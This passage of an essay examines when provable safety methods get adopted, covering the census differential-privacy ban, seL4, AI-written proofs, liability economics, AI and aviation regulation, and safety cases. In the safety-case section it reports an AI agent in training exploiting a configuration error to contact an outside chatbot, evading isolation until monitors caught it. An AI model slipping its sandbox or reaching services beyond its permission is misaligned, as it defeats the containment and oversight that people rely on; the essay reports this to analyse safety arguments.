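The Association of Public Data Users opposes the order and argues in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that it will leave less privacy, less usable data or both. Rural areas are likely to lose the most detail. In Kansas alone, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people. Abowd expects most political mapmakers to find coarse redistricting data unusable. Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, published a protest that many other leading computer scientists signed.

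It is uncertain how much data will disappear. APDU reports that the yearly results of the American Community Survey are delayed indefinitely. The Data Foundation's *Understanding DAO 216-26* says that the bureau plans to move that survey fully to the permitted methods by 2029, and that its leaders told a statistics conference they were not discontinuing any data products.

The department banned a provable method that was already in use, but not because a heuristic performed better. The ban also covers record swapping and synthetic data. The law still requires confidentiality, so the bureau now has to maintain it by publishing less.

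The old system's drawbacks were much easier to see than its benefits. A town notices when its population figure is wrong, and the people who lost accurate data had lawyers and political allies. Most residents who gained privacy didn't know it, because people don't find out that noise kept them from being identified.

### Software with machine-checked proofs

Engineers can prove far more about ordinary software than about a neural network, because they know what each line should do. The main obstacle to such proofs was the cost of labor. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that proving seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, a program with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

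A microkernel is worth this effort because everything else on the machine depends on it. If it correctly keeps programs apart, a fault in an unproved program cannot spread to a critical one. Public research funding paid for most of the original proof, which benefits users who could not have afforded it.

The same applies to CompCert, a compiler that turns C programs into machine code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls it one of the first major successes in large-scale software verification. Its proof shows that the machine code behaves as the source program prescribes. Without this proof, a compiler bug could undo what engineers had established about the source. Its developer, Xavier Leroy, found that programs compiled with an early version ran about 12% slower on average than those compiled with GCC, a standard compiler, at a common optimization setting.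 Many control programs have time to spare, so the slowdown matters little for them.

Cloud providers often stop short of a full proof. They describe a system's design in a language such as TLA+, and a program then searches a model of the design for sequences of events that break a rule. In Amazon's DynamoDB database, this search found a way to lose data that took 35 steps, which ordinary tests would be unlikely to hit. The anonymous guide *Formal Verification & Fuzzing* says that Amazon and Microsoft now routinely write such descriptions, though its evidence of how common they are is weak. The search checks only the design, not the running code, but it takes far less work than a full proof. The provider pays for this work and is also answerable to its customers if their data is lost.

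AI has now reduced the labor for some proofs dramatically. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries, for which its model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks. All the libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs and watch for crashes. The project turned these tests into proofs:

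1. The researchers expressed the expected result of each fuzz test as a property of the compiled program, namely that it exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes.
2. Claude tried to write a proof. When it found a bug that made the property false, it could patch the program first.
3. The core of Rocq, a long-established proof checker, accepted or rejected each proof.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs assume a single-threaded program on a modeled RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. They cover 239 entry points, so other parts of the same libraries may still contain bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length as about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed,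 including a buffer overflow in the widely used libexpat library.

The few weeks spent on 123 libraries are not directly comparable to the 20 person-years spent on one kernel. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a program does not crash, so a library that returns the wrong answer without crashing would pass. Most servers also use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published machine-checked proof of a complete x86 program running under Linux.

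Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected cheaper proofs to change the economics of verification completely. He argued that an AI that invents a false proof does little harm, because the checker rejects the proof and the AI has to try again. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that proofs have become cheaper, but point out that the checker does not test whether the property is the right one to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this view. Still, the view fits Anthropic's choice of task, because "does not crash" is the same property for every library and the fuzz tests had already shown where to apply it.

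Even after a program has been proved correct, people may not use it, which *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists as a separate obstacle. If Claude had to patch a library, the proof applies to the patched version, which the library's maintainers still have to accept. They would also need a new proof after later changes. Anthropic and Theorem bore the cost of these proofs, which no customer or authority had asked for.

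### Does a common pattern explain adoption?

These cases suggest that people adopt provable methods when the property to be proved is easy to state, the component is small, and someone is held responsible if it fails. We check this in the table.

| Case | Easy property? | Small component? | Who answers for failure? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Yes, avoid the ground | Yes | The Air Force | In service |
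| ACAS Xu networks | Yes, avoid collisions | The networks are, whole encounters are not | Aircraft makers and operators | Research benchmark |
| Census tables | Yes, one formula | Yes, the noise step | The Census Bureau | Used for 2020, banned in 2026 |
| seL4 | No, a full specification | Yes | Makers of systems that use it | In use |
| Fuzz-tested libraries | Yes, no crashes | Mixed | Often nobody | Proofs written, uptake unclear |

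Having a small component to verify seems to have made the most difference. The ACAS Xu networks are small enough to verify, but the important property also depends on how two aircraft move over many decisions. With run-time assurance, by contrast, engineers can choose a backup and a monitor for which they can prove the important property.

It helps adoption if the property to be proved is easy to state, but this isn't necessary. seL4 needed a long specification, which its developers accepted because so many other programs would rely on the result. An easily stated property matters more now that AI can write the proofs, because stating the property is a larger share of the work left to humans.

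The census is the strongest evidence against the pattern as a sufficient explanation. The formula, the noise step and the bureau's legal duty were the same in 2026 as in 2020, yet the department banned the method. The ban makes more sense if one also considers who bears the burden of a guarantee and who benefits from it. The Air Force pays for Auto GCAS, which saves its own pilots, and a cloud provider pays for design checks that help it keep its customers. In the census, people who needed accurate local figures got less accurate ones to protect everyone else's privacy. Support for a guarantee may be fragile when the people who bear the burden are not the people it protects. This explanation is plausible but untested, since there is only one clear reversal.

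Successful cases alone are also poor evidence of what causes success. Suppose 200 components each have an easy property, a small size and a responsible owner, and ten of the owners adopt a proof. Someone who studied only those ten would find all three features every time and might conclude that together they lead to adoption, although 95% of the owners with the same features did not adopt a proof. Projects that considered a proof and dropped it are much harder to find because they rarely publish a report.

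A fairer test would choose the cases before looking at the outcome. For example, many national statistical offices have similar confidentiality duties, and all of them can use differential privacy. Comparing the offices that adopted it with the ones that refused would show much more about what made the difference than another list of famous proofs.

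## What would make users require certificates?

Companies would have more reason to use certified methods if they bore more of the losses from accidents, or if buyers could see which products were safer. Either change could raise demand even if the methods did not improve. Laws, contracts and insurance could all have this effect, but the main rules for learned systems do not currently require proofs.

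A simple model shows why it matters who bears the loss. A company gains from choosing the certified method if

p × L × s > c

Here p is the reduction in the yearly probability of an accident, L is the loss an accident causes, and s is the share of that loss the company bears. The yearly cost c includes lost performance and verification.

Suppose a certificate costs $500,000 per year (c) and lowers the annual probability of a $100 million loss (L) by 0.01 (p). It prevents an average of $1 million in losses per year, twice what it costs. A company that bears 20% of the loss saves only $200,000 and chooses the heuristic, while one that bears the whole loss saves $1 million and chooses the certificate. The decision changes when the company's share of the loss (s) is 0.5, although the performance gap between the certified method and the heuristic is the same throughout.

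Only accidents that the certificate would prevent count toward p. If attackers mostly use rotated images, a certificate against small pixel changes might lower the yearly probability of an accident by 0.25 percentage points instead of a full point. It would then prevent $250,000 in losses per year, and the company should decline it even at s = 1. The model also assumes that the company can estimate p. A developer who has never heard of adversarial examples will treat p as zero, whatever value of s the law sets.

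### Safety that buyers cannot see

A company that sells its system to others also has to persuade customers, who can measure accuracy in a trial but rarely see the accidents that a safety method prevents. Suppose a real certificate is worth $1 million a year to a customer and costs the seller $500,000. If customers believe that one in five sellers who claim to have one is telling the truth, they will pay at most $200,000 extra. An honest seller then loses $300,000 per customer and drops the certificate, which makes the remaining claims even less believable. The economist George Akerlof described this mechanism in 1970, using the market for used cars.

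A signal solves the problem if only an honest seller can produce it, and proofs meet this condition unusually well. If the seller supplies the network and a proof that a separate program can check, the customer doesn't have to trust the seller's word. But the customer must still understand what the proof covers. A seller could truthfully advertise a "certified robust" classifier with a radius of 1/255, and few customers would know that the guarantee covers only tiny changes to the input.

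Outside assessors provide another kind of signal, which depends on their reputation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a program in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The program includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, because an assessor who hopes for a job at the company is less believable. Assessors can examine properties that nobody can yet define mathematically, but customers have to trust their judgment.

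### What the rules require today

The table shows what role a proof about a learned system plays in the main rules and standards.

| Rule or standard | Role of a proof | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not mentioned, but usable as evidence | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Explains how to produce one | Voluntary, published in 2023 |
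| European aviation guidance | One possible kind of evidence | Detailed specifications proposed |
| US aviation approach | Not required, evidence agreed case by case | Early projects |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 (aviation) | Not required, approach based on performance | Draft |
| Medical-device rules, US and EU | Silent | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Silent | Covers products marketed after December 9, 2026 |

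The AI Act places its strictest technical requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which suppliers may achieve with backup or fail-safe plans. Suppliers must take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". A certificate would be one such measure, but adversarial training or a monitor for suspicious inputs could also qualify.

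Article 15 requires suppliers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and Article 13 extends this to robustness. Neither article distinguishes between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. One supplier could therefore report that its classifier withstood attacks on 75% of test images, while another reported a certified accuracy of 40%. The first figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the second is a lower bound, but a customer who did not know this would probably buy the first product. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Requiring suppliers to report the two figures separately would help certified products without forcing anyone to use them.

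*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Much of the provisions' practical meaning will come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. If a standard accepted a sound verifier's output as evidence of robustness, a certificate would save the company some of the work of demonstrating compliance another way.

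Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed the requirements partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines first. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, for standalone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028, for those built into products. The law postponing them, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

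ISO/IEC 24029-2, the most relevant international standard, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, including how to state the property and choose a method. The standard gives buyers and sellers a common vocabulary, but nobody has to follow it unless a contract or law refers to it.

### Aviation keeps learned systems away from the most dangerous tasks

Aviation has the strictest safety targets, but its regulators have kept machine learning out of the functions where a failure would be worst rather than require proofs for it. Aviation engineers give each function an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, will initially accept no learned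 components at levels A and B. Its reasons are limited experience and a lack of accepted ways to show that such components are safe.

Below those levels, EASA sets objectives and leaves the choice of method largely to the applicant. One objective is to provide quantifiable bounds on how well the model will perform on new data. In the simplest case, an applicant could test the model on 10,000 independent examples and add 1.2 percentage points to the measured error rate to get an upper bound with 95% confidence. This would be a kind of statistical certificate, but it would cover only average performance, not the response to any particular input. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive tests with theoretical analyses, which may include robustness guarantees.

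A joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace concluded that formal methods can help assess the stability and robustness of learned models for several key objectives, but its report deliberately recommended no particular method or tool. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that applicants still lack regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use for some of EASA's central concepts. A manufacturer that pays for a proof therefore cannot be sure how much other evidence the proof will replace. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act.

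EASA also does not relax its requirements for a learned component just because it is part of a larger system. This may weaken the incentive to build a proved guard around a neural network, because the manufacturer may still have to assure the network to its full assigned level even though the guard can make the aircraft safer.

The US regulator, the FAA, started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, at the low assurance level D. The company submitted test results and described the network's design, training data and operating conditions. The FAA then agreed on how the company could show compliance, with no general requirement for a proof. But the FAA also wants evidence about the finished model, including its sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input does). A Lipschitz bound would provide the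 evidence on sensitivity.

A committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing a common standard for both sides of the Atlantic, ED-324 / ARP6983. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft, describes an approach based on performance thresholds and accepted error rates. The first edition covers only models trained offline on labeled examples, and only up to level C. It excludes information security, and with it defenses against deliberate attacks. It also excludes reinforcement learning, so certified policies and safe exploration cannot be approved under this edition.

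The committee began work in 2019. In August 2025 it was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026. The page also lists an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, with a target date of June 2027.

Ordinary aviation software provides a better precedent for creating demand. Since 2011, a supplement called DO-333 has allowed manufacturers to replace some required tests with formal proofs. If a proof costing $500,000 a year replaced $400,000 worth of tests, its net cost would be $100,000. A company that bears only 20% of the loss in the example above would then choose the proof. Letting proofs replace tests can therefore have the same effect as a large increase in liability, without making proofs compulsory.

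### Medical devices

Medical-device rules give makers less reason to provide proofs. In the US, most AI devices reach the market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has no certificate, the newer one doesn't need one. The maker of a certified classifier might even have difficulty showing equivalence if the classifier is noticeably less accurate on ordinary images.

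The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a disease. If the certified classifier finds 850 cases and the heuristic finds 950, the certified one misses 100 more, and its certificate would have to prevent serious harm to about 100 patients to make up for them. That is unlikely if nobody is attacking the images. The same rule could favor a proof for an insulin pump's dose limiter, because the component is small and its limit is easy to state.

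### Contracts, courts and insurers

A customer can make a certificate a condition of purchase. The contract would name the property, the perturbation radius, the verifier and the share of test inputs that must pass, and the customer could check the result before paying. In the example with s = 0.2, an extra payment of more than $300,000 a year would make the seller choose the certificate.

The US government tried to create such a market for secure computers in the 1980s. Its evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, required formal verification of the design for the highest class, A1. Digital Equipment Corporation developed a security kernel for its VAX computers to meet this requirement, but canceled it in 1990 before it went on sale, partly because it expected too few customers. A strict standard creates little demand if buyers can still choose a cheaper product with more features.

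Courts can increase s after an accident. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident times the loss. In the example, the certificate costs $500,000 and the probability times the loss is $1 million, so a company without the certificate would be negligent and would have to pay for an accident that the certificate would have prevented. Knowing this in advance, the company would choose the certificate.

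A company sued for not using certificates could not necessarily defend itself by showing that its competitors don't use them either. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although most tugs at the time had none. But radios didn't make tugs worse at towing, whereas a CIFAR-10 network certified at a radius of 8/255 is about 45 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the best undefended one. A court would be unlikely to consider using such a network a reasonable precaution. A lawsuit over a missing safety filter would have a better chance, because the filter's performance loss can be close to zero.

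The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software and does not require the victim to show negligence. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Courts must presume that a product is defective if the victim shows that it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A company could use a mathematical proof to show that its product was not defective, though the directive doesn't mention such proofs.

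Liability can also discourage companies from looking for proofs. Suppose a company runs an incomplete verifier and it fails to certify 60% of the test inputs. Many of those inputs may be safe, but in a lawsuit the result could look like a warning that the company ignored. A lawyer might advise the company not to run the verifier. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting companies that act promptly on what they find.

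Higher liability has no effect on a company that cannot pay. A startup with $20 million in assets loses at most $20 million in a $100 million accident, so its s cannot exceed 0.2, whatever a court orders. Compulsory insurance can solve this only if the premium depends on the risk. If the insurer charges everyone the same, an insured company loses almost nothing in an accident and has even less reason to pay for a certificate. If the insurer lowers the premium by up to $1 million for certified systems, the company gains from choosing one.

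Insurers have created demand for safety technology before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, combined insurance with inspections because it had to pay when a boiler exploded. Today's cyber insurers commonly ask whether a customer uses multi-factor authentication and keeps backups, because they have learned from claims that these matter. Insurers have no comparable experience with certificates for learned systems. An insurer would need about 2,300 combined years of operation from certified systems, and as many from uncertified ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting that certificates lower the yearly accident rate from 2% to 1%. Certified methods are used so little that nobody is likely to collect this evidence soon.

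### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Requiring one is a way to demand strong evidence without demanding a proof. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 and that other industries with dangerous equipment later adopted them. The US Food and Drug Administration has recommended them for infusion pumps since 2014.

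A safety case for a delivery drone might claim that the drone will not leave its permitted area. This claim could rest on four others:

- The safety filter blocks every action that would take the drone outside, if its model of the drone is correct. This can be a proof.
- The real drone matches the model within stated limits. This requires measurements.
- The position sensors are accurate enough, which requires tests.
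- The maintenance staff will replace worn parts in time, which depends on training and supervision.

If the proof is certain and the evidence for each of the other three claims gives 99% confidence, there is still up to a 3% chance that at least one claim is false. Better sensor tests might reduce that chance, but a better proof would not. Engineers can see this only if someone has written down the whole argument, not just the certificate.

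AI companies have begun to adopt the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. The process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

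An incident that September shows how such an argument can partly fail. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, since it cannot yet count on the model to behave well. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes how an agent exploited a configuration error on September 20 to send questions to an outside chatbot. This disproved the claim that the model could not reach the internet. Monitoring did detect the behavior, as claimed, within 15 minutes, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. Isolation depends on ordinary software and network rules, so engineers could prove parts of it correct, as they did for the seL4 microkernel. Proofs may therefore be useful in safety cases for language models long before anyone can prove anything about a model's intentions.

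Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but criticize how AI researchers write them. Aerospace safety cases cover the design decisions that made an engine safe, while those for AI models rest mostly on tests before release that found nothing wrong. One published example lists evidence that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks but gives no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. The danger is "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made. An independent reviewer with the power to stop a release reduces this danger, but a weak argument is still harder to detect than an invalid proof, which a checker rejects automatically.

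### Should the law demand proofs?

Governments could skip these incentives and require certificates by law, but legislators might choose the wrong property. A legislator who followed the research literature in 2018 might have required certified robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Phishing detectors would then have lost much of their accuracy to gain protection against small changes, while real attackers kept submitting entirely new web pages. Correcting such a rule can take years. The aviation committee has spent seven years on its first edition.

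Supporters of mandates can reply that the law should state a goal and leave the exact property to standards, which are easier to revise. Feakins and colleagues defend safety cases partly because they allow this flexibility. But a law that only states a goal also lets companies choose tests instead of proofs, so it gives up much of what a mandate is meant to achieve. I think that loss is acceptable for image classifiers, where researchers still disagree about which changes matter. For a drone that must stay out of an airport, the law could reasonably name the property, which is unlikely to become outdated.

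Mandates might also strengthen the false sense of security that Cullen and colleagues warn about, because buyers may take a legally required certificate as an official promise of safety. A label stating the certified property, the assumptions and the permitted failure rate would help buyers who read it. But buyers can be misled just as badly without certificates, for example by the near-zero attack success rates that developers reported for several language-model defenses. False reassurance is therefore a reason to regulate how companies describe any safety evidence, whether or not it includes a proof.

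Small companies would suffer most from a fixed verification cost. An annual cost of $500,000 is 0.05% of sales for a company that sells $1 billion a year, but 25% for one that sells $2 million. Exempting small companies is a poor solution where a small company's drone can do as much damage as a large company's. It would be better to reduce the cost by publicly funding verified components that everyone can use. AI-written proofs should also help.

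Large companies may welcome strict rules. OpenAI supports mandatory national safety requirements and two California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. It already uses outside assessors, so it could probably comply more easily than a new competitor. Legislators should therefore ask smaller developers what compliance would cost them, though this advantage does not show that competition is OpenAI's motive or that the rules would be bad.

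The most serious objection to a mandate is that it could keep out systems that would prevent more harm than they cause. Nobody can prove that a Waymo car will never seriously injure anyone, because nobody has an exact model of how pedestrians and other drivers behave. If the law had required that proof and humans had driven the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove, there would have been about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

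This objection is much weaker against a mandate for a single component. Suppose, as in the example above, that a proved safety filter costs $500,000 a year and prevents $1 million in losses. An operator that bears only 20% of the loss will not buy the filter voluntarily, so a mandate makes society $500,000 a year better off. If the law instead required a proof for the entire system, and this reduced performance by $3 million a year to prevent the same accidents, society would be $2 million a year worse off. Legislators therefore need an estimate of the particular component's performance gap before deciding whether to require a proof. Even a well-chosen mandate may not last if the people it burdens are not the ones it protects, as the ban on the census method suggests.
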